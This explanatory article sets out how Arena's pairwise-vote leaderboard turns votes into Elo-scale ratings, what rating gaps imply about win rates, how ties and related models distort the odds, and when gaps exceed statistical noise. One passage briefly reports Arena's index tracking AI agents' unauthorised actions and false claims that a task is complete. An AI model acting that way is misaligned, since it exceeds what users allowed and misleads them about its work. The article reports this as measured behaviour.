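# What rating gaps from pairwise preference votes imply about differences in AI capability and safety

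## What is a preference rating and how is it made?

A preference rating is a number that summarises how often people choose one AI model's answers over those of other models. Websites that publish such ratings show a visitor two answers to the same request, or prompt, hide which models wrote them, and ask which is better. A statistical procedure then turns the votes into a ranked list, usually on the Elo scale used in chess. Most of the models are large language models, programs that generate text in reply to a written prompt. The best-known list is the text leaderboard of the website Arena. The version that Arena (2026) published on 22 November ranked 427 models on 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second at 1,520.

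Arena has changed its name twice, so studies from before 2026 use older names for the same leaderboard. It began as a PhD project at the University of California, Berkeley, and opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, under the research collective LMSYS. LMSYS published the launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), on 3 May, about a week after the site opened, when Arena had roughly 4,700 valid votes. The project moved to its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and became LMArena. It shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

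### From prompt to vote

A battle is one comparison on the site. The user writes their own prompt, on any subject, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. In a sample of prompts printed in *Chatbot Arena*, a December 2023 post by LMSYS, one user asked for five suggestions on how to write software with fewer bugs, and another asked for a scene from a novel in which a wicked lamia coils around a wisecracking adventurer. The user reads the two answers, continues the conversation if neither is clearly ahead, and then votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and it draws a new pair for the next round.

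*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the method, gives a practical reason for asking people to compare two answers instead of marking each one out of ten, for example. It is hard to hold so many different judges to one grading standard. They don't need a shared standard to choose the better of two answers.

The voters are self-selected, and Arena's *FAQ* describes them as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%; no other language reached 2%. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on a single reply from each model.

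The site chooses which models face each other, and its policy has changed over the years. In the first week, the organisers paired models that they expected to make strong matches, then switched to uniform sampling. Chiang and colleagues later favoured the pairs whose next result would most reduce statistical uncertainty. Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, publicly available models typically have an equal chance of selection, though Arena may adjust this. Every battle includes at least one public model, and the other may be an unreleased model under a codename. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the list. Because some pairs still meet more often than others, the calculation gives less weight to each battle in a frequent match-up, so that these match-ups do not dominate the result.

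Arena discards any vote cast after the models' names are visible. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it also filters out conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity (under 4% of votes in July 2025) and surplus copies of very common prompts (around 10%). Since September 2025 it has also excluded users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous. In March 2026 Arena began converting a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it started counting those votes. Voters in these battles tended to favour the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena now estimates both effects alongside the ratings and corrects for them.

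### Elo's running update

Arena first computed its ratings with the method that chess federations have used for more than 60 years. If two players have ratings A and B, the expected score of the first player is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

The 400 is a convention. It makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of 10 to 1. After each game the first player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and the expected result, times a constant K:

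new A = A + K × (S − E)

Here S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

Arena's early code, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, started every model at 1,000 and set K to 4. An upset moves the ratings further than an expected result does. For example, when a model rated 1,100 meets one rated 1,000, the formula gives the favourite an expected score of 0.64. If the favourite wins, it gains 4 × (1 − 0.64) = 1.44 points, and the ratings become 1,101.44 and 998.56. If it loses, it drops 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 points to 1,097.44, and the underdog rises to 1,002.56.

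Elo's update gives recent games more weight than old ones. This suits chess, because players improve and decline, and a federation can update a rating without going back through all of a player's games. A language model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers, normally stay fixed after release. A model that won last month and lost today has not got worse in between, but Elo's update still gives more weight to today's result.

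The order of battles can change the ratings substantially. Suppose two models start at 1,000 and each wins 50 of their 100 battles against each other. With K set to 4, the first model finishes about 66 points behind if all its wins come before its losses, and about 66 points ahead if they all come after. Real votes are better mixed than that, but LMSYS still saw considerable variability in the early ratings. It first responded by shuffling the record of battles 1,000 times, recomputing the ratings each time and combining the results, and then replaced the rating method in December 2023.

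### Fitting all the votes at once

The replacement was the Bradley-Terry model. Its history, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, goes back to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. The model gives each competitor one fixed score. If two competitors have scores a and b, the probability that the first wins is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

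An equivalent statement is easier to work with. The odds of a win are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, and the model sets their natural logarithm, the log-odds, equal to the difference in scores:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b

Apart from the units, this is the same curve as Elo's. In December 2023, Arena kept the curve but changed how it calculated the ratings. Elo's method goes through the battles one at a time and adjusts the ratings after each one. Unlike a chess federation, Arena had a complete record of past results, so it could calculate the ratings from all the battles together.

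Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, can estimate the scores from the votes. Each battle becomes one row of a table that has a column for every model. The row holds +1 in the first model's column, −1 in the second model's column and 0 everywhere else, and the outcome is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate. The order of the rows doesn't affect the result, so in the example of the two models with 50 wins each, the estimated difference is always zero. If one model wins 64 battles out of 100, the difference is ln(64/36), or about 0.575.

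With more than two models, the fit also draws on indirect evidence. Suppose voters choose model X over Y in 64% of battles, and Y over Z in 64%. Differences in scores add up, so the odds multiply, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that X beats Z about 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. This lets a site rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair, but it is a strong assumption that score differences add up in this way. The 427 models on Arena's November list form 90,951 pairs, each with its own win rate, and the Bradley-Terry model describes all of them with 426 free numbers. Fang and colleagues point out that it cannot represent a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where X tends to beat Y, Y tends to beat Z and Z tends to beat X.

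The method also requires each model to stay the same, but a company that serves a model from its own computers can alter it without notice. When LMSYS adopted the new method, it stopped pooling the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found the older version ahead by 1,201 points to 1,152. Voters may have preferred the older version. But LMSYS also considered that the users or their prompts may have changed around July, or that the older version, by then withdrawn from the site, may have had an unfair advantage because it had never faced the newer models. LMSYS put the March version back online to collect new votes, and it was still performing well after the first 1,000.

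### What the points mean

Bradley-Terry scores are in log-odds, which few readers would recognise, so Arena converts them to the Elo scale by setting the two formulas equal. A difference of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, which is ln 10, or about 2.303, in log-odds. One unit of log-odds is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7, Elo points. The model that won 64 battles out of 100, with a score difference of 0.575, leads by about 100 points, which agrees with the expected score of 0.64 in the Elo example. Arena calls the conversion "purely cosmetic", since it doesn't change any predictions.

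Both formulas use only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any predicted win rate. The scale therefore needs an arbitrary reference point. Arena's early code set one by fixing LLaMA 13B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, at 800 points. A rating of 1,527 is meaningful only in comparison with other ratings from the same calculation, such as another model's 1,520.

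For the same reason, rating levels from separate leaderboards cannot be compared. Arena calculates ratings separately for each subject area, using a different set of votes and a different reference level. On the same day, Gemini 4 Carbon had a rating of 1,527 on the overall text list and 1,549 on the software list (Arena, 2026). The 22-point difference does not show that the model is better at software than at other things. Readers can instead compare its lead over Gemini 4 Argon within each list, which was 7 points overall and 1 point on software. A weekly Chinese report on the rankings, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), prints a warning beside its tables against comparing scores across boards.

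The basic Bradley-Terry model covers only wins and losses, so ties need a separate rule. The common solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Scale AI's *Methodology* describes this rule for the company's own rankings. Arena's early code applied it by entering every battle twice, so a win became two wins and a tie became one win for each model. It also treated "both are bad" as an ordinary tie, so a vote that both answers were bad affected the ratings in the same way as a vote that they were equally good.

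### Preference, capability and safety

A vote records which of two answers a person liked better. Capability is what a model can get right, such as writing software that runs, and a voter may never check this. Safety concerns what a model does when a request is harmful or when it acts on someone's behalf. Everyday chat seldom tests this. In the data of Chiang and colleagues, an automatic filter flagged only 3% of user requests as unsafe.

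Arena now measures some of these things separately. In June 2026 it opened a leaderboard for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, and ranked them on behavioural signals such as how often users had to correct them. In October it added an "Alignment Index", which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. Neither would be needed if votes already measured these things well enough. A rating gap is, by construction, a prediction about votes. But the preference rating is still the number most readers see first, and it is easy to take a higher one as a sign that a model is more capable or trustworthy. How much does a rating gap reveal about differences in capability and safety?

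## What does a gap of a given size say about who wins?

For a model that leads another by d points, the Elo formula gives an expected score of

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When every vote is decisive, this is simply the probability of a win.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the higher-rated model | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | 1.03 to 1 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 1.06 to 1 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 1.12 to 1 |
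| 50 points | 57.1% | 1.33 to 1 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 200 points | 76.0% | 3.16 to 1 |
| 400 points | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |

Small gaps predict very little about a single battle. Up to about 100 points, each point adds roughly 0.14 percentage points to the higher-rated model's expected score. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon gives it an expected score of 51%, so if users compared the two models a hundred times and never called a tie, they would prefer Carbon about 51 times. Each point adds less when the gap is larger, and going from 300 to 400 points adds only 6 percentage points.

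Leaderboard ranks can therefore make models look further apart than they are. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the post that released the code behind the rankings, lists a top ten calculated from 2025 votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash came tenth with 1,061. That 63-point gap implies an expected score of 59% for Pro and 41% for Flash in battles between them.

Differences between generations of models are much larger. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) calculated that the average rating of the models in Arena's battles rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024. They estimated that a model drawn from the later battles would have an expected score of about 78% against one drawn from the earlier battles, leaving about 22% for the older model. For a single pair 245 points apart, the formula gives 80%. The 78% is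 presumably an average over pairs with many different gaps, which is lower because the curve flattens as the gap grows.

### The same win rate from different improvements

A vote does not record how much better the preferred answer was. With a gap of 100 points, voters choose the higher-rated model 64% of the time. That model may be slightly better on every kind of prompt, winning 64% of battles on each. Or it may win every battle on 28% of prompts and be even with its rival on the rest, since 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.64. It could even be the worse model for some purposes. If it wins 80% of battles on three-fifths of prompts and 40% on the others, the total is again 64%.

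A 100-point gap could therefore mean a large improvement for a user whose work falls within the 28% and no improvement for a user whose work falls outside it.

A large gap also doesn't require a large improvement. Suppose two models give the same answers, except that one always adds a short example that every voter likes. That model would win every battle, and its lead under the formula would have no upper limit. Now suppose a model avoids a serious error that its rival makes on one prompt in twenty, and voters always notice. If the two are even on everything else, the better model's win rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 52.5%, a gap of only about 17 points. Avoiding those errors could still matter more than adding the examples to a user who depends on the answers.

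Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, describes the same problem statistically, calling the distance between a win rate and 50% the preference margin. Lee lets this margin vary from prompt to prompt, so the overall margin is an average. Among pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median margin was 32 percentage points, which is a win rate of 82% or about 265 Elo points. Lee cautions that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, so this is not the typical difference between two models a reader might be choosing between. Models near each other on a leaderboard usually have much smaller margins, and the mix of prompts in the average matters most for them.

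### What ties do to the numbers

In the 1.8 million battles from May 2023 to August 2024 that Chen and colleagues examined, 18.7% of votes were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad", so over a third of votes produced no winner. An expected score of 64% therefore doesn't mean that the higher-rated model will win 64% of battles outright.

The forecast also depends on how the rating treats ties. Suppose two models are 100 points apart and 36% of the votes between them are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the higher-rated model wins 46% of the votes outright, and ties add 18 percentage points to bring its expected score to 64%. If the calculation leaves ties out, that model wins 64% of only the votes that name a winner.

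| Rule behind a 100-point gap | Leader wins | No winner | Leader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as half a win | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| Ties are left out | 41% | 36% | 23% |

The second row describes a weaker lead, although the gap is the same. If ties counted as half wins, those votes would give an expected score of 59% and a gap of only 63 points. Lee also found that margins shrink when the calculation includes ties. A 100-point gap therefore represents a weaker lead on a leaderboard that drops ties than on one that counts them as half wins.

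Under the half-win rule, a gap can also shrink because voters become harder to satisfy, even if their preferences between the two models stay the same. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions did not change. From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, and the share of decisive votes fell by almost as much. The stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes stayed flat, at 66.5% on average. If the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%, about the drop over those months, counting the other votes as half wins reduces the stronger model's lead from about 82 points to 65.

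Statisticians have long had models that predict ties instead of splitting them. In the version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a judge calls a tie when the difference between two competitors seems smaller than some threshold. Davidson's version of 1970 is simpler to calculate with. If g is the difference between two scores in log-odds, the three outcomes occur in the proportions

win : tie : loss = e^(g/2) : ν : e^(−g/2)

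where the constant ν sets how common ties are. If evenly matched models tie 36% of the time, ν is 1.125. At a gap of 100 points the leader then wins 42% of battles, ties 35% and loses 23%. At 400 points it wins 69%, ties 24% and loses 7%. Its odds among decisive votes are still 10 to 1, as the Elo scale requires, but it wins far fewer than 91% of all battles.

One constant for all pairs is too crude. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted both tie models to 1.37 million Arena comparisons among 129 language models and found errors above 10% on ties. Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues (2025), in conference slides of the same title, put the prediction error of the Rao-Kupper model at 10% to 20%. Some language models tie more often than others of similar strength. Ameli and colleagues therefore gave each language model its own tie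 parameters and added the contributions of the two models in each pair to get that pair's threshold.

On the votes used for fitting, the Rao-Kupper version's typical error in the predicted number of ties per pair fell from 104 to 23 with ten such parameters per model, and to 17 with twenty. On the tenth of the data that Ameli and colleagues had held back, the error fell from 67 to 32 with ten parameters but was back at 66 with twenty, because the largest version had fitted chance patterns in the training votes. Changing the statistical model made little difference to the ranking, particularly near the top, so ties affect what a gap means for individual battles more than they affect the order of the models.

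### Does a tie mean that two models are equal?

The half-win rule treats a tie as evidence that two models are close and so pulls their ratings together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. If someone asks for the capital of France, two models of very different ability will probably both be right, leaving the voter nothing to choose between. The tie then reflects how easy the prompt is rather than how close the models are.

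Tang and colleagues tested the idea on three sets of Arena battles, covering text chat, web search and questions about images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. They went through the battles in order, predicted each outcome from the ratings so far, and then updated the ratings. In one version they skipped the update after every draw, but still had to predict draws. This raised the prediction accuracy of each of four rating systems by an average of 0.5% to 3% in relative terms. For example, the accuracy of a Bradley-Terry system on the search battles rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random had almost no effect, so the improvement did not come from using less data.

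They also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on prompts with the lowest difficulty grade and 35% more likely on those with the lowest subjectivity grade. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly affected how often they drew. Draws were slightly rarer, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate, only in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps.

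This is good evidence that easy prompts produce ties, but weaker evidence that ties are unrelated to how close two models are. Davidson's formula, in which closeness does affect ties, also predicts a nearly flat curve. With the numbers above, a gap of 200 points lowers the share of ties only from 36% to 32%. Lee used observed win rates between pairs instead of ratings and found that ties were concentrated among pairs with small margins. The gains in accuracy are also small, and they come from systems that update after every battle, while Arena now fits all its votes at once.

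A single tie is weak evidence that two models are equally good. The cause of a tie matters most when the prompts change. If users write more easy prompts that end in ties, counting each tie as half a win for both models will bring their ratings closer together, even if the models differ as much as before on all other prompts.

### Can one score per model fix all the odds?

Even without ties, the table at the start of this section depends on the assumption that a given gap implies the same win probability for every pair of models. When two models have met often enough, their head-to-head record is a test of this assumption.

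Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B are two sizes of one Meta model, with about 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that the larger one won 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes against each other, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 105 points. Their results against shared opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3%, or a gap of about 73 points. With so many votes, chance would typically move the observed rate by only about half a percentage point, so chance does not explain the difference.

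The assumption that fails here is Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. For pairs, it leads to the same rule as the Bradley-Terry model, that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons.

A year later the economist Gérard Debreu described a case where the axiom fails, using two recordings of the same piece of music. Later writers retold it with a red bus and a blue bus. Suppose commuters are equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If a blue bus starts running on the same route, it should take passengers mostly from the red one. But under Luce's axiom the odds between the car and the red bus stay even, so if the two buses are equally attractive, the car's share falls from a half to a third.

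A small difference in quality may also decide more battles when the two models are near-copies. Someone choosing between two almost identical recordings can judge only the few details that differ, so the one with the better details should win reliably. Choosing between either recording and a different kind of music depends much more on taste. The same could be true of two versions of a language model. An answer's appeal varies with the prompt and the voter, but for closely related models it tends to vary in the same direction, and this shared variation cancels out when voters compare the two.

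Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before using any votes, they sorted the pairs by how the models were related. A pair could be two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula for each kind of relation:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = k × (a − b)

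Unrelated pairs have a k of 1. With a k of 1.37, a 100-point gap has the effect of a 137-point gap. A predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. The main analysis dropped ties and used the 2,650 pairs with at least 50 decisive votes.

| Votes and treatment of ties | Versions of one model | Sizes of one generation | Other models of one lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24, ties left out | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
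| 2023–24, Davidson's tie model | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2023–24, ties as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 2025, ties left out | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

In the main analysis, the multiplier is larger for more closely related models, as the theory predicts. The 95% confidence intervals are 1.20 to 1.76 for versions, 1.14 to 1.34 for sizes, and 1.01 to 1.19 for models from the same lab. The estimate for versions is the least certain because it is based on only 17 pairs.

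The replication on newer data provides weaker evidence. It used about 136,000 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025, a thirteenth as many votes as the first analysis. Taken together, the three multipliers clearly differ from 1. But when Bakshi and colleagues applied the same minimum of 50 decisive votes per pair, each multiplier's interval reached or nearly reached 1. The newer results are consistent with the earlier ones but could not have established the effect alone.

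Counting ties as half wins reduces the effect because related models also tie more often. In the older data, 44% of votes between versions and 43% of votes between sizes had no winner, compared with 35% for unrelated pairs. The extra ties move the expected score towards 50%, which partly offsets the more lopsided decisive votes. On a leaderboard that counts ties this way, the discrepancy should therefore be smaller than the 1.37 suggests.

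Timing probably doesn't explain the effect. Arena shows new models often after launch, frequently against their predecessors, and voters or prompts may differ in those weeks, but the multipliers hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues estimated a separate score for each model in each week. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launching together does not produce the effect.

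Similar wording seems to be part of the cause. In the 2025 votes, pairs whose answers shared more wording had more lopsided results, and the models' family explained little more after accounting for this. In the 2024 votes, family still mattered after accounting for similarity in wording or formatting. Voters may also differ in how much they like a trait that related models share, and Arena's data cannot separate this from the effect of comparing two similar answers.

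Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes cannot be used to test the red-bus prediction itself. Bakshi and colleagues tested it with four language models as judges, which chose among two or three answers to 200 Arena prompts. Adding a near-copy of one answer, rather than an unrelated answer of similar strength, raised the odds of the judges choosing the other answer over the copied one by about 11%, because the near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. But when answers were compared within a single prompt, the average increase was only 3%, and the interval included zero. Some of the effect may therefore be due to related models doing well and badly on the same prompts.

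None of this changes the order of a leaderboard much. About 89% of the older votes were between unrelated models, for which the ordinary formula works well. After Bakshi and colleagues corrected for family relations, the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the original. Ratings changed by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, and no two versions or sizes of the same model changed places. Rock-paper-scissors cycles also seem to matter little, since a more flexible statistical model that allows them barely improved predictions of new votes.

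The error is in the predicted odds between related models, which a company needs to judge whether a new version is better than the old one. On votes held back from the calculation, the original ratings made those odds about 9% too close to even, measured in log-odds. Related models were typically about 80 to 90 points apart, and at that distance a 10% correction moves the win rate by only about one percentage point. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, which were 63 points apart in the 2025 list, the same correction would raise the higher-rated model's expected score from 59% to 60%.

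The published multipliers can't be reliably applied to new models. When Bakshi and colleagues estimated the correction from older votes and applied it to later releases, it tended to overshoot, and they could not show that it improved predictions of who would win. A company can instead collect votes directly between the two versions. In simulations based on the fitted multipliers, about 260 decisive votes between two related models were enough to estimate their win rate with a typical error of 3 percentage points. In the same simulations, using the ordinary formula on votes against unrelated opponents left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes there were.

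## When is a gap larger than the noise?

A different set of votes would have produced a slightly different rating, so Arena publishes a margin beside each one. In the weekly list that 凤凰网 reprinted on 30 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 ± 10 points, a confidence interval from 1,517 to 1,537. If Arena collected its votes again many times from the same kinds of users and recalculated the interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the rating that an unlimited number of such votes would give.

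### Two ways to calculate an interval

The bootstrap imitates that repetition on a computer. A program draws votes at random from the real record, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has a set as large as the original. Some votes appear several times and others not at all. The program recalculates the ratings from this new set, then repeats the whole process hundreds of times. The middle 95% of each model's recalculated ratings is its interval. For example, if one model won 64 of 100 battles against another, it will win between about 55 and 73 in most of the redrawn sets. The interval for the 100-point gap between them is therefore about 35 to 173 points.

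Recalculating hundreds of ratings hundreds of times takes a lot of computing, and a formula can replace it. For two models with n decisive votes between them, let p be the estimated probability that the first model wins, and let y be 1 for each vote it won and 0 for each vote it lost. The formula uses two quantities:

H = n × p × (1 − p)

G = the sum of (y − p)² over all votes

The variance of the score difference, in log-odds, is G / H². H measures how much the votes should scatter if the Bradley-Terry model is right, and G measures how much they actually scatter. With many models, H and G become matrices and the formula becomes H⁻¹GH⁻¹, which statisticians call the sandwich formula because G sits between two copies of H⁻¹.

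In the example, H and G are both 23.04. The variance is 0.043, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.208 in log-odds, or 36 Elo points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 71 points, so the interval runs from 29 to 171, close to the bootstrap interval. LMArena's Arena-Rank code also uses a formula, which *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes as a faster alternative to the bootstrap.

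The sandwich formula is useful when G and H differ, as they do when ties count as half wins. Suppose two evenly matched models have 32 wins each and 36 ties. For each tie, y and p are both one half, so ties add nothing to G. This reduces G to 16, while H stays at 25. The margin is 54 points, compared with 68 from a formula that assumes G = H.

If the calculation leaves out the ties, 64 votes remain and the margin rises to 85 points. Counting each tie as half a win shrinks a small gap and its margin by the same proportion, so leaving out the ties does not make the models harder to tell apart. Arena's lists fit this pattern. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon had a margin of 10 points on 4,273 votes with ties included, and 13 points on 3,309 votes without them. Leaving out the ties kept 77% of the votes, and 77% of 13 is 10.

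### How many votes a gap needs

For two evenly matched models, p is one half and H is n/4, so the variance is 4/n and the standard error is 2/√n in log-odds. One unit of log-odds is 173.7 Elo points, which makes the standard error about 347/√n points. The 95% margin on the gap is 1.96 times as large:

margin ≈ 681 / √n

Here n counts only decisive votes between the two models. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many votes.

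| Rating gap | Votes until the margin equals the gap | Votes for an 80% chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 116,000 | 237,000 |
| 5 points | 18,500 | 37,900 |
| 10 points | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 20 points | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 50 points | 190 | 390 |

A company planning a test should use the larger numbers. If the true gap is 10 points and the company collects 4,600 votes, the observed gap will fall below 10 about half the time, and the test will miss a real difference.

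Most of the evidence on a public leaderboard is indirect, and each indirect vote reduces a gap's margin of error less than a direct vote does. Suppose two models never meet but both face opponents of similar strength whose ratings are already known exactly. The gap's margin then combines the margins of the two models' ratings. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 9,300 decisive votes per model, or about 18,500 in total. Direct battles between the two models would take a quarter of that total.

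Published margins shrink more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, had a margin of 8 points on 7,252 votes in 凤凰网's July list, 5 points on 27,189 votes in September and 4 points on 45,277 votes in November. Starting from the July margin, the rule predicts about 4 points in September and 3 in November. Part of the reason may be that opponents' ratings are uncertain too. Leading models also play many weaker ones, and a lopsided battle adds less information about a rating than an even one. The rule therefore gives the minimum number of votes a leaderboard needs, and the published margins are the better guide for any particular model.

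### Reading the November list

These were the ten highest-rated models in the list of 30 November:

| Model | Rating | Margin | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | ±10 | 4,255 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | ±5 | 28,856 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | ±8 | 5,611 |
| Muse Wonder | 1,512 | ±6 | 17,102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | ±6 | 18,959 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 | ±4 | 45,277 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 | ±3 | 84,109 |
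| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 | ±8 | 5,842 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 | ±5 | 22,920 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 | ±4 | 64,030 |

If the errors in two ratings are independent, the margin on the gap is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For Carbon and Argon, it is √(10² + 5²), or 11.2 points. Carbon's 7-point lead is smaller than this margin, and the interval for the gap runs from −4 to 18. The votes are compatible with a small lead for Argon or a lead for Carbon more than twice the published size, so they don't show that the two are equal.

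Most of this uncertainty comes from Carbon, which has the fewest votes in the top ten. If the ratings and Argon's 5-point margin of error stayed the same, Carbon would need about 18,000 votes, four times as many as it has, for the 7-point lead to exceed its own margin.

Checking whether two models' intervals overlap, as many readers do, is too strict a test. Carbon's interval, from 1,517 to 1,537, overlaps with that of Gemini 4 Neon, from 1,504 to 1,520. But the gap between them is 15 points and its margin is only √(10² + 8²), or 12.8, so Carbon is ahead on an ordinary 95% test. The intervals would stop overlapping only if the gap exceeded 10 + 8 = 18 points. Requiring a gap that large assumes that chance pushed one rating down and the other up by nearly the full margin at the same time, which is much less likely than an error of that size in one of them. When both models have the same margin,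 a gap of 1.41 times that margin is enough, rather than the 2 times needed to pass the overlap test.

Errors in two ratings are not exactly independent. A lucky vote between the two models raises one rating and lowers the other, which makes the gap less certain. An error in a shared opponent's rating moves both ratings in the same direction and largely cancels out of the gap. These effects can be small on a long list. If 427 equal models all met equally often and the calculation held their average rating fixed, assuming independence would understate the margin on a gap by only about 0.1%, but real match-ups are less regular. Anyone who has the votes can avoid assuming independence by calculating the gap in every round of the bootstrap and taking the middle 95% of those gaps.

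### From uncertain ratings to uncertain ranks

Arena publishes a rank spread beside each rating, showing the best and worst ranks consistent with the models' confidence intervals. A model's best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limits are higher than its lower limit.

On a slightly earlier Arena list, for example, Carbon was rated 1,526 ± 10. No model's interval lay entirely above Carbon's, so Carbon's best possible rank was 1. Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, had upper limits above Carbon's lower limit of 1,516, so its worst possible rank was 3. Further down the list, the ratings were closer together and the spreads were wider. The model in tenth place could have ranked anywhere from 4th to 21st.

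Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is an even stricter test of a difference than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. In the same list, Claude Opus 5.5 had a rank spread of 3 to 10 and counted as tied with Carbon because both spreads included rank 3. But its confidence interval ended at 1,513, below the lowest value in Carbon's, and the gap between their ratings was 19 points, with a margin of about 12. The rank spreads overlapped because each model could be third, though in different scenarios for the other models' ratings. The gap and its margin are therefore a better way to compare two particular models.

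A model's rank depends on many comparisons at once, so it has more chances of a false alarm than a single gap does. If 45 models were equally good and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a model would on average appear to differ from about two of the other 44. Neuhof and Benjamini corrected for this on a public set of about 140,000 Arena battles, using the 45 models with more than 2,000 battles each.

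For each model, they tested which of the 44 others were significantly better and which were significantly worse. They used Holm's procedure, which sorts the results from strongest to weakest, with an error allowance of 2.5% on each side. The strongest result must have a p-value (the probability that equal models would differ at least this much by chance) of at most 2.5%/44. The next must have one of at most 2.5%/43, and so on until a result fails. The numbers of significantly better and worse models give a rank interval that contains any given model's true rank with at least 95% probability, provided that the scores and their estimated errors are sound.

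The corrected intervals were identical to Arena's rank spreads for 23 of the 45 models, wider for 21 and narrower for one. Most changes were small, and one of the largest was for Claude Sonnet 4, whose range grew from 27th–32nd to 25th–35th. Gemini 2.5 Pro remained alone in first place, and the next seven models still had no reliable order.

The correction probably changes so little because the overlap test is already strict. When two models have equal margins of error, intervals that just fail to overlap correspond to a one-sided error rate of about 0.28%. Holm's threshold starts at 0.057% for 44 comparisons but rises to 0.28% when nine remain. Arena's rule has no formal correction for multiple comparisons, but it is stricter than necessary for each pair, which partly compensates.

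Neuhof and Benjamini also simulated leaderboards whose true order they knew. Intervals made by bootstrapping the ranks contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Models that are truly tied share a range of ranks, and an interval has to include the whole range. Holm's procedure achieved at least 98% in both cases. Arena computes its rank spread by comparing intervals for ratings rather than by bootstrapping ranks, so the 66% figure does not apply to it directly.

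### Can a handful of votes change the leader?

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the order of a leaderboard. Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, they estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models, and picked the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead. They then removed those votes, recalculated the ratings and checked whether the order had reversed. Every reversal they report is therefore real, though the search may have missed others that needed fewer votes.

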